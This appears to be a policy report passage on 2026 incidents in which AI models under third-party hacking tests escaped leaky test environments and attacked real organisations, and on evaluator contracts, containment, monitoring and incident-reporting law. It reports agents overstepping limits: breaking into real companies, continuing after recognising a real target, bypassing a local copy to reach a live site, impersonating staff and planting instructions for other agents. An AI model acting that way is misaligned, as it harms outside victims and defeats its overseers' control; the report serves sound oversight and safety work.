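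Evaluators have started to attract funding. Vals AI, which builds tests of industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is sending staff to work inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time employees, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

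This growth may do little to solve the problem that Irregular exposed. A benchmark for industry tasks does not replace a simulated corporate network under attack, and the total number of evaluators does not show how few could take over a particular test at short notice. Even METR is in demand from several organizations at once. Its list of evaluations includes partnerships on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It also contributed to the review of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and is discussing a review with UK AISI.

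### What a shared evaluator does well

Sharing an evaluator helped spread the warning. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models. If the two developers had used separate evaluators, Anthropic's search would have revealed nothing about the network in OpenAI's tests.

This is a real advantage, though Irregular itself failed to notice the fault for about half a year, and the warning reached OpenAI because another client looked. The advantage also depends on the evaluator's willingness to pass bad news on to other customers, so SC Media wants contracts to require evaluators to do this.

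A shared evaluator can also fix a fault for all its clients at once. After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing the models, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The change may also have affected every client's results, because Irregular says that some scenarios are less realistic without the internet. Models could score lower on those scenarios than they would have before the change, without being any less capable.

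Scores are also easier to compare when one evaluator gives two developers' models the same tasks under the same conditions than when two firms run their own tests. Even a flawed test can rank models correctly if the flaw affects them equally. But the ranking does not help a developer decide whether its model has crossed a fixed danger threshold, which is usually the purpose of the test.

### How financial regulators treat critical suppliers

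Banks have a similar problem with cloud computing, where many of them depend on a few providers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, allows this but requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must also have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business.

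DORA also lets the European financial supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, how heavily important firms rely on it and how hard it would be to replace. A lead overseer can then demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The recommendations do not bind the supplier directly, but as a last resort national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

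The UK has a similar regime, also in force since January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the financial regulators set those suppliers' duties. A critical supplier must report serious incidents to the regulators and to the client firms affected.

A comparable register for AI testing would let an authority see in advance that several frontier developers depended on one company of about 45 people. Inspections might find an open network before a model did. An exit plan would require each developer to identify, before a crisis, who could take over its hacking tests. At present, there might be nobody who could do so within three days.

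The comparison is limited because the financial rules are mainly about keeping services running. Irregular did deliver its tests, but in an environment that put outsiders at risk. Rules modelled on DORA would therefore deal best with a loss of capacity, partly with a defective environment, and hardly at all with a misleading test, which can run perfectly and still give the wrong answer. A large cloud provider can also afford a compliance department, whereas the same duties could take up much of a small evaluator's staff time and discourage the competitors that the market needs.

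### Second evaluators, rotation and public testing

Hiring a second evaluator works well against misleading results and lost capacity. If each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of running a flawed test, the chance that both tests are flawed is 1%. When only one is flawed, the two results may disagree and give the developer a reason to investigate. But if each evaluator also has an independent 10% chance of a defective test environment, the chance that at least one is defective is 19%. Adding a second evaluator without improving containment therefore exposes outsiders to more risk.

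A second evaluator also needs time and access. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on its use. Two evaluators sharing such a connection may each be able to do only half as much testing.

Another developer could serve as the evaluator. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had run their own safety tests on each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Both had the necessary staff and computing power, and they relaxed some external safeguards for each other. But the models were already public, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was not available during the testing period. Giving a direct competitor an unreleased model with its safeguards off requires far more trust.

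Technology might reduce how much developers and evaluators need to trust each other. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's weights. Both sides first used a hardware check to approve the program that would run. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a protected area of Google's machines, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This method could open the market to evaluators that developers do not know well. However, it suits question-and-answer tests better than a day-long attack on a simulated network. If every evaluator used Google's protected area, a fault there would also affect them all.

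Rotation, in which developers change evaluators at fixed intervals, could expose more developers to a hidden defect. EU law already requires large public companies to change their auditors periodically, generally after ten years, but that rule aims to stop auditors from getting too close to their clients. Suppose that four developers rotate among four evaluators every quarter, so that no two share one at the same time. A fault at one evaluator that lasts from January to late July, as Irregular's did, would reach three of the four developers, one after another. Rotation helps only if people find faults before developers switch evaluators, and it also interrupts each developer's series of comparable results.

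The case for public testing capacity is stronger. A government institute does not need a developer's fees, and UK AISI noticed its own incident within about three days and contained it within an hour of the alert, far quicker than Irregular's half-year. Still, UK AISI nearly missed the problem. Nobody was watching the test itself, and general security monitoring caught the problem because an agent had used the Tor anonymity network. Public evaluators also depend on what developers let them see, as UK AISI found when it could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. A government institute is useful as an additional evaluator but would be a poor choice as the only one, since its faults would then affect every developer.

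Unlike these remedies, a second, independent barrier makes each test environment safer. If the environment's configuration and a separate network block each fail in 10% of cases, both fail in 1% of cases. The expected number of affected developers in the earlier example then falls from 0.4 to 0.04, even if all four share one evaluator.

Anthropic now asks its outside cyber testers for several such barriers. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to find a way out of the test environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A live monitor should end any run that leaves its scope. When few evaluators serve the market, this is efficient, because Irregular can do the work once and protect all its clients. But if the same hurried employee sets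 up every barrier, one mistake can defeat them all. A client would avoid that problem by doing its own inspection of the network before the run, if its contract allows this.

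## What testing contracts cover and what they leave out

Whether a developer may inspect an evaluator's network before a test depends on their contract, and almost none of these contracts are public. In November 2025, OpenAI published a few excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and one excerpt makes the agreement's terms and conditions confidential.

Those excerpts, on confidentiality and publication, are rare examples of wording from real evaluator contracts. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) is a standard set of terms for any company that supplies goods, services or software to OpenAI. It doesn't mention evaluators, but the contract excerpts call the evaluator "Supplier", so the terms probably apply to OpenAI's evaluators unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Anthropic has published the practices it has asked outside testers to follow since the incidents, but it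 does not say whether its contracts include them.

The rest is inference from penetration testing, an older practice in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems. According to SC Media, security teams know how to define the targets of such a test, list excluded systems, specify credentials and write stop conditions. They also require notice if the tester comes across production data, and agree on how long to keep evidence and when to destroy it. These terms depend on the test environment working as both sides expect. Nothing public confirms that Irregular's contracts followed this pattern.

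Developers probably had more influence than evaluators over the terms of these contracts. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, and a firm of 45 people would struggle to renegotiate OpenAI's standard terms. If a contract lacks a useful protection, the developer could probably have got it by asking.

### Scope and isolation

A scope clause lists the systems that the tester may and may not attack. In a penetration test, the client usually owns the targets and can give permission, while in an AI hacking test like Irregular's, the targets are simulations on the evaluator's machines. Neither party can authorise an attack on anyone else's systems.

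A clause that names a fictional company as the target fails if the network is open to the internet and the name leads to a real business. Listing internal addresses is safer than giving only a name, though Irregular gave its models both and a few still attacked the real site.

The scope of a test has to appear in the model's prompt as well as in the contract, because a model, unlike a human tester, has only the prompt to work from. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Even a detailed prompt can leave gaps. UK AISI's prompt named systems that were out of scope, but OpenAI reports that the prompt did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet.

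In October 2026, another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, was testing AI agents when they probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events, none of which exposed private data. Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026) reports that Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and returned to the live site twice. Epoch has since proposed informed consent before testing as a minimum standard, which presumably means asking the owner of any real system that a test may interact with.

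The contract must also specify who is responsible for isolating the test environment and who checks that it is isolated. OpenAI's supplier terms require the supplier to configure its firewalls to allow only a "pre-established set of permissible traffic flows". If those terms applied to Irregular's tests, and the two companies had established which traffic was permissible, the open route to the internet looks like a breach. A lawyer could still argue that the clause is meant only to protect OpenAI's data from intruders, not to contain a model.

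A bigger weakness is that OpenAI's terms do not require anyone to test the network before a particular run. They require regular reviews of security controls, with a risk assessment and an independent audit at least once a year. The supplier must also announce material changes to its infrastructure in advance. A yearly audit could easily miss a mistake like Irregular's, and a supplier cannot give advance notice of a change it makes unknowingly.

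Anthropic fills this gap by asking testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. However, its published list doesn't require the evaluator to send Anthropic the result, so Anthropic may still be relying on the evaluator's word.

### Lowered safeguards, monitoring and stopping

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are public or ready for release, but it provides versions with fewer safeguards when a test requires them. Permission to use such a version makes sense only if the model is confined, but a contract may grant it without that condition. The permission then still applies if the isolation fails. In Irregular's tests, the models had lowered safeguards and an internet connection, a combination neither side had intended. UK AISI deliberately chose both for its own test.

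A contract could end permission to lower a model's safeguards if the model can reach the internet, unless the developer has approved the combination. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards and for internet access, but did not say whether it would consider them together.

Stop conditions in a penetration test usually rely on a person to stop and call the client if they come across production data. An evaluator cannot rely on a model to do this, since Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and carried on. OpenAI's supplier terms require continuous monitoring of network traffic and prompt action on alerts, but do not specify what should end a run. Anthropic's list is more specific and requires the monitor that ends a run to be given the scope of the exercise, cover the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and alert a person.

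If the monitor's instructions wrongly describe the environment as offline, the monitor may treat a real website as part of the simulation. A contract could therefore also require a simple alarm that any outside connection triggers.

Someone also needs to cover monitoring when staff are absent. Neely reports that Trajectory disclosed a gap in oversight that arose when a manager went on medical leave, so a contract might reasonably require a named deputy.

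Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because models that face an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. That check could have caught Trajectory's impossible task. It would not have prevented the January incident unless someone repeated it during the run, since the early version of Opus 4.6 knocked its own target offline partway through.

### Evidence and incident notice

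OpenAI's terms require a supplier to keep logs from its intrusion-detection systems for at least a year and hand over audit logs on request. When the agreement ends, the supplier must delete or return all "OpenAI Data", whichever OpenAI prefers, except backups and anything the law requires it to keep. The definition covers any information the supplier collected for OpenAI in the course of its work, which probably includes transcripts of test runs. If OpenAI chose deletion and someone discovered a fault a month later, the evaluator might have network logs but no transcripts.

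OpenAI also offers some evaluators "zero-data retention", which presumably means that it keeps no copy of their prompts or the model's answers. This protects an evaluator's secret test questions from the developer. But the developer would then be unable to search its own transcripts, which Anthropic did in July, and the evaluator would have the only copy.

OpenAI's supplier terms require a supplier to give written notice within 48 hours of becoming aware of an actual or suspected "Security Incident". The definition covers only events within the systems of the supplier or its subprocessors: unauthorised access to OpenAI Data, its misuse, disclosure, alteration or destruction, and any disruption to its availability or integrity. On a plain reading, the clause may not require notice when an OpenAI model breaks into an unrelated third party's website, because the data at risk belongs to that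 party and is held on its machines.

Another clause comes closer to covering a faulty test environment. It requires a supplier to "promptly notify" OpenAI of any vulnerability that could compromise the integrity of its services or performance. An open network in a supposedly sealed test is arguably such a vulnerability, regardless of whose test reveals it. But the clause sets no deadline and does not specify what the notice must contain. It also appears under a heading about third parties and the technology supply chain, so an evaluator could reasonably read it as covering only faults in bought-in software or services.

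SC Media argues that most incident clauses provide only engagement-scoped notice, which requires the evaluator to report only problems in the client's own tests. Infrastructure-scoped notice would also require it to report a defect in any environment those tests used, even if the defect was discovered during another client's test.

### Confidentiality, inspection and subcontractors

A confidentiality clause can make it harder for an evaluator to warn other clients about a problem. In one of OpenAI's excerpts, confidential information includes what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's products and the work the evaluator produces, and the evaluator may use this information only to perform its services for OpenAI. If an evaluator found a fault in its own network by reading transcripts of an OpenAI model's runs, it could probably tell another client that the network had been open, but explaining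 how it knew or showing the transcript would be much harder to justify.

One excerpt allows disclosures that the law or a court requires. None of the excerpts contains an exception for warning other clients or the owners of affected systems, although the full contracts may. Irregular did tell OpenAI about related incidents at other labs. Its other clients may have agreed to this, or Irregular may have decided that its contracts did not forbid it.

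In its August 2025 paper, the Frontier Model Forum also asks assessors to follow strict data-handling rules, maintain confidentiality agreements and control access, but it does not mention reporting defects in their own test environments. Before 2026, developers seem to have worried more about leaks from evaluators than about what their models might do from inside evaluators' systems.

SC Media complains that buyers often cannot inspect an evaluator's infrastructure, but this may apply less to OpenAI than to smaller customers. OpenAI's supplier terms allow it, or an auditor it chooses, to review a supplier's records and facilities during the agreement and for a year afterwards. OpenAI must give reasonable notice, which is difficult when a test takes two or three days, and may check only whether the supplier complies with the security terms. A review of documents would also show only how the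 supplier meant to configure the network. An inspector could have found the fault at Irregular only by trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment. OpenAI's account of the incident does not mention any such inspection.

The same terms require a supplier to hold its subcontractors to security rules at least as strict as its own, vet them before they start and at regular intervals, and name the critical ones on request. Because subcontractors only have to match the supplier's rules, gaps in those rules can carry over to them. For example, if an evaluator doesn't have to report a network fault that leaves OpenAI's data untouched, its cloud host may not have to either.

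Such a clause also cannot do much about a flaw that nobody knows of. According to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI's models got out in the Hugging Face incident through a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, software that OpenAI used in its test environment.

### SC Media's proposal

In October 2026, SC Media published an opinion piece proposing that AI testing contracts add a run record, infrastructure-scoped notice and a right to retrospective mapping. It names no evaluator that already works this way.

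The run record borrows from the way companies manage changes to their live software. When something breaks months after a change, engineers need to know which version was running, with what settings, and who approved it. SC Media wants evaluators to keep a dated record of every run with the following information:

- the version of the environment, or of the harness, the software that connects the model to the test
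- the effective network policy, meaning what the machines could actually reach
- the list or range of targets
- the model and its safeguard settings
- the tenancy mode, which shows whether clients shared an environment or had separate copies
- the dates of the test
- an identifier for finding the stored evidence

The word "effective" is essential because a record that only copied the agreed policy would have listed "no internet access" for Irregular's runs, and would have been wrong in the cases that mattered. SC Media does not explain how to establish the effective policy. The software could, for example, try to reach an outside address at the start of each run and save the result.

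A record of the safeguard settings used in testing would also let the developer check whether an evaluator had switched off more protections than agreed.

Infrastructure-scoped notice would apply to material errors such as a containment defect, a mistake in the network policy or a fictional target that leads to a real system. SC Media suggests requiring notice only when the error is in a configuration, harness or shared service that the client's runs used. The notice should identify the affected runs, the dates when the faulty configuration was in use and the control that failed. It should also state whether any activity occurred on an outside network, what evidence the evaluator has examined and what evidence is still missing.

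A right to retrospective mapping would let a client ask the evaluator to check all its past runs and report which ones used a configuration later found to be faulty. This is hard to do from scratch because logs expire, people change settings without recording which jobs used them, and the staff who run the tests may work separately from those who maintain the harness. SC Media argues that the right would push evaluators to keep good records before anything goes wrong. It would also give smaller customers the kind of direct answer that frontier developers tend to get through their close relationships with evaluators.

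### One defect, two clients

A hypothetical case shows how the clauses work together. It is realistic enough, since Irregular uses one evaluation platform for several leading labs. Suppose an evaluator does 3,000 runs for client B in May. 1,800 runs use version 12 of an environment, which has an unnoticed connection to the internet, and the other 1,200 use version 11, which is sealed. In July, while running in version 12, client A's model breaks into a real company, and the evaluator discovers the fault.

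| Type of notice | Without run records | With run records |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-scoped | B hears nothing unless the evaluator searches B's runs and finds a problem | B hears nothing by default, though the evaluator could quickly identify the 1,800 exposed runs |
| Infrastructure-scoped | B learns that some of its May runs may have been exposed and has to treat all 3,000 as suspect | B learns which 1,800 runs were exposed, when, and which control failed |

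Engagement-scoped notice requires the evaluator to tell client B about a problem only once it finds the problem in B's runs. This gives the evaluator a reason not to look, because a search could turn up something embarrassing and expensive. Run records make searching easier but do not oblige the evaluator to search. A right to retrospective mapping would let B demand to know whether a defect affected its runs, but B would first have to hear about the defect, perhaps from the press.

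When notice is scoped to infrastructure, the suggested trigger depends on whether B's runs passed through the faulty configuration. Without records of which configuration each run used, the evaluator does not know this, so it can either send B a vague warning or delay while it reconstructs what happened. An evaluator that kept such records can send a useful notice as soon as it has matched the runs.

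B still has to find out whether its model harmed anyone. The rate in Anthropic's July review was about one break-in per 23,500 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in in 1,800 exposed runs is roughly 7%, so B will probably find no victim. It should recheck its test results anyway, because web access may have inflated them, and if B released the model in June, it may have relied on them.

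In the real case, OpenAI's models had broken into a website, so even ordinary notice, limited to a client's own engagement, might have covered OpenAI's incident. It is less clear whether such notice would cover a client whose runs were exposed but did no harm. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular mentions in its account whether Irregular gave its clients lists of such runs.

### Objections to the proposal

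Small evaluators could find the extra work expensive, but much of the run record could be automatic. Inspect Cyber, an open-source tool from the AI Security Institute, defines a hacking test in two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure it needs. An evaluator could save both files with every run. At 100 kilobytes each, records for 10,000 runs would take one gigabyte. The files describe the intended setup, so the evaluator would still have to add a connection check, but that is a small job for a company that builds simulated corporate networks.

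The larger costs are likely to be rebuilding older systems to produce the records and having lawyers and engineers assess each defect. Those costs fall more heavily on a firm of 45 people than on a large one. Developers that want the protection could fund it through the fees they pay.

A notice might also reveal another client's secrets. SC Media argues that the evaluator need not disclose other customers' confidential information, since B needs to know only which of its own runs used the faulty version. This approach protects transcripts and model names well but identities less well, because there are only a few frontier developers and B might guess from the timing who had been testing a new model in July.

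Even if client B's contract requires the evaluator to notify B of a defect it learned about through client A's test, A's contract may forbid it to use that information. A's contract therefore needs an exception that lets the evaluator describe the defect to other clients without naming A.

If evaluators reported every bug, clients might soon stop reading the notices. SC Media's narrow trigger is a reasonable answer, but the evaluator will usually decide which defects are "material", and it has a reason to play them down. Contracts could avoid some arguments by listing events that always count, such as any successful connection from a sealed environment to an address outside the permitted list. Good records would further reduce the number of notices, because the evaluator could leave out clients whose runs never used the affected version.

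The most serious objection to relying on better contract clauses is that better engineering matters more. A second network block could have prevented the break-ins, while a notice sent in July came too late to stop the one in January. OpenAI's supplier terms also suggest that a clause may achieve little by itself. If these terms applied to Irregular, it was already required to block unapproved traffic and monitor its network continuously, yet the connection stayed open for about half a year.

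This objection is largely right about preventing harm to outsiders. It is a weaker argument against the proposal, because even good engineering sometimes fails, and clients then need to know which runs to examine. Different failures also need different remedies, as ComplexDiscovery argues. UK AISI's test needed clearer scope and live monitoring, and a better seal would not have helped.

Contracts can also make sure the engineering gets done. A party can sign a promise that "the environment is isolated" without checking whether it is true. A duty to deliver the result of a connection test before the first run would have forced someone to check. This is probably the most useful term a developer could add, and it would cost very little.

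### What the companies have changed

Anthropic has gone furthest, asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its list of practices. It says the external hacking tests resumed with those practices in place, but its own statement is the only evidence. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. The list focuses on prevention and contains no duty to report defects, keep run records or map past runs. Anthropic plans to refine the guidance and is preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

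OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review was to cover how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees on scope and sets expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions. OpenAI also promised clearer processes for incident notification, which could include infrastructure-scoped notice, and said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other labs to discuss shared practices. It does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. In November it announced agreements with four evaluators, but these concern access to OpenAI's models and systems, not the safety of the evaluators' own networks.

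Irregular reports that it took immediate technical steps by disabling the affected evaluation, reviewing the relevant logs and adding safeguards. It is also expanding manual review of what models do in tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

When Irregular described its changes, those most closely related to contracts were still plans. It intends to agree on each challenge's setup, assumptions and parameters with customers and document them, which could provide much of the information needed for a run record if Irregular stored it with each run. It also wants companies to agree in advance on a framework for sharing forensic evidence such as transcripts, which would help with the confidentiality problem. Irregular promised a white paper on best practices, and OpenAI said it would contribute, but the paper does not appear to have come out by early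 December. Irregular has not publicly committed to notifying every client whose runs used a faulty environment.

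## Who is told when a test causes harm, and when

When a model breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, the computer's owner, the evaluator's other clients, the government and the public all have reason to want to know. In the Irregular case, they found out at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine, and nobody notices |
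| April | The first break-ins in Anthropic's July report |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three victims, but reaches only two |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
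| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms Gemini's break-ins |

Constantin places all the break-ins in May, but Anthropic dates its earliest ones to April and January. The delays below are ranges where a company gave only the month. The first figure for Gemini assumes that Irregular told Google between 27 and 31 July.

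| Who waited | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic's warning to Irregular | Irregular's notice to OpenAI | 2 |
| Anthropic's victims | The earliest April break-in | Anthropic's notice | 88–117 |
| Anthropic's victims | Anthropic's discovery | Anthropic's notice | 3 |
| The public, about Claude | Anthropic's discovery | Anthropic's report | 6 |
| The public, about OpenAI's models | Irregular's notice to OpenAI | OpenAI's account | 6 |
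| The public, about Gemini | Irregular's notice to Google | Google's confirmation | 49–53 |
| The public, about Gemini | The May break-ins | Google's confirmation | 110–140 |

Almost all of the delay in telling the April victims came before anyone knew there was something to report. Most reporting laws set deadlines that run from discovery, so even a strict law would have informed these victims at most three days sooner. About seven weeks of Google's delay, however, came after Irregular's warning.

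### The evaluator's other clients

None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU requires an evaluator to warn its other clients about a fault, so only a contract can require it. Developers have no duty to warn one another either.

Irregular told OpenAI within about two days, roughly the deadline for security incidents in OpenAI's standard supplier terms. UK AISI detected its own incident on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. It spent part of that time reviewing 122 runs to establish which models had done what.

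It is less clear what Irregular told clients whose test runs used the open network without breaking into anything. Constantin reports that Irregular informed "the relevant developers" in late July, which may mean only the four developers whose models did harm.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) helps explain why this kind of warning falls outside the law. These slides from a May workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define incident reporting as a formal notice to a government authority, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. Legislators have written rules for reporting, but sharing still depends on goodwill and contracts. Workshop participants saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities,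 according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### The outsiders whose systems were attacked

Victims need a warning most urgently but have the weakest claim to one. They have no contract with the evaluator or the developer, and under the AI laws, reports go to governments, not to them.

Data-breach laws protect individuals, but they mostly make the organisation that holds the data responsible for reporting a breach, and in this case that organisation is the victim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company responsible for personal data must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. California gives a business 30 days to tell affected residents.

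The two victims that Anthropic reached had not detected anything, so they could not have reported the break-ins before Anthropic told them. If GDPR applied to them, their 72 hours to report began with Anthropic's message on 27 July and ended on 30 July, the day Anthropic published its report.

Whether the law required a report also depends on what data the model took. GDPR treats the email addresses that Opus 4.7 downloaded as personal data and counts unauthorised access or deletion as a breach. California's narrower law covers an email address only together with a password or security answer that opens the account. Anthropic has not published enough about the data or where the victims are based to settle the question.

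The developer or evaluator may also have a copy of the stolen data in its transcripts. It could then have its own duties under GDPR, but GDPR was written for organisations that choose to collect data, and applying it to an accidental theft by a model would be new.

The victims relied on voluntary notice. Anthropic contacted all three organisations, though on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. It also contacted the team that runs PyPI, where Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package. Irregular says that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but gives no dates or numbers. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns that other organisations may have no comparable process for notifying third parties.

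Victims can also lose evidence if they are notified late. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim that did so and was notified on 27 July would already have lost its records of any break-in before 28 April. The same article reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a separate breach. Once a victim's logs have expired, the developer's transcript may be the only detailed record left, so the victim needs a copy of the relevant parts as well as a warning.

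### What governments require

Several laws require someone to report serious incidents, but none of those in the table applies to an evaluator because of its testing role.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Did the Irregular break-ins qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
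| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Frontier developers to a state office | 72 hours | No, and probably not under the future rules either |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Possibly |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | The same providers to the AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly; the closest fit among the AI rules |
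| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data to their regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware | Probably, if the victim is subject to EU law |
| California's data-breach law | Businesses that own the data to affected residents | 30 days | Depends on the data |
| The US CIRCIA law on critical infrastructure | Attacked companies to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | 72 hours | No, because the rule is not final |

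SB 53 requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

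Nobody was hurt in the Irregular incidents, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no model's weights were involved. The fourth form, which involves a model deceiving its developer, comes closest because Anthropic found biased reasoning in its models, but nothing published suggests that the models deceived Anthropic to get online. So an AI model can break into several companies without SB 53 requiring its developer to tell the state.

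New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition, which included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, which might have come close to meeting that definition. Amendments in 2026 brought the definitions largely into line with California's. The shorter deadline survived, but it applies only to events that meet the amended definitions.

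The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an incident in which a model exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify even if it caused no physical harm.

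The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials deliberately conducted outside a laboratory, and an accidental attack from a supposedly sealed environment fits it poorly. A developer would therefore have a good argument for not reporting an incident with an unreleased model, and a much weaker one if the model was already on the market.

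The Code of Practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the Act, commits them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. If the Code covered these tests and the break-ins were serious enough, Anthropic's deadline was 29 July, five days after it identified them.

In the United States, companies in critical sectors such as energy will have to report substantial attacks on themselves once CIRCIA's rules take effect. The final rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* explains. Even under the final rule, the duty to report would fall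 on the attacked company, which may not know about the attack.

Developers' own promises did not fill this gap. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic. It did find that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 security standard, but that promise is triggered by a model's abilities, not by harm it has done.

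*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much broader rule. Before releasing a system, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe. Any event that weakens one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. A break-in would qualify if the developer had claimed that its tests were contained or that the model respected limits, even if it harmed no one. But the proposal ties these cases to public release, so a model still in testing might not have one.

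The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they told any regulator. They may have told one privately.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the first US government guidance written for this kind of accident. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Unlike SB 53, it addresses evaluators as well as developers. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

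The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. The limits may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The definition does not require injury, a minimum amount of damage or an outside victim.

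Most of the Irregular break-ins appear to meet this definition. Nobody told Opus 4.7 to attack a real business, and leaving outsiders alone was at least an implicit limit, though a developer could argue that the model was following instructions because its target and the real company had the same name. The agencies also list an agent exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error as a possible control incident, so the open network does not rule the break-ins out.

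A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A hacking test that ran with an unnoticed internet connection would seem to qualify, even if the model never left the simulation. The evaluator would then have a near-miss to report as soon as it found the connection, even before it knew whether anyone had been harmed.

The exclusion for attackers' instructions creates a gap. At UK AISI, one agent tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. If a second agent had obeyed them and attacked someone, its behaviour might count as instructed, and therefore not as a separate control incident.

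The last three practices concern reporting. Practice 8 is about affected parties, practice 9 about government and practice 10 about the public. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green summarise them in the National Law Review:

- **Affected parties:** Organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were only a stepping stone to another target. They should give the victims' security teams timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers.
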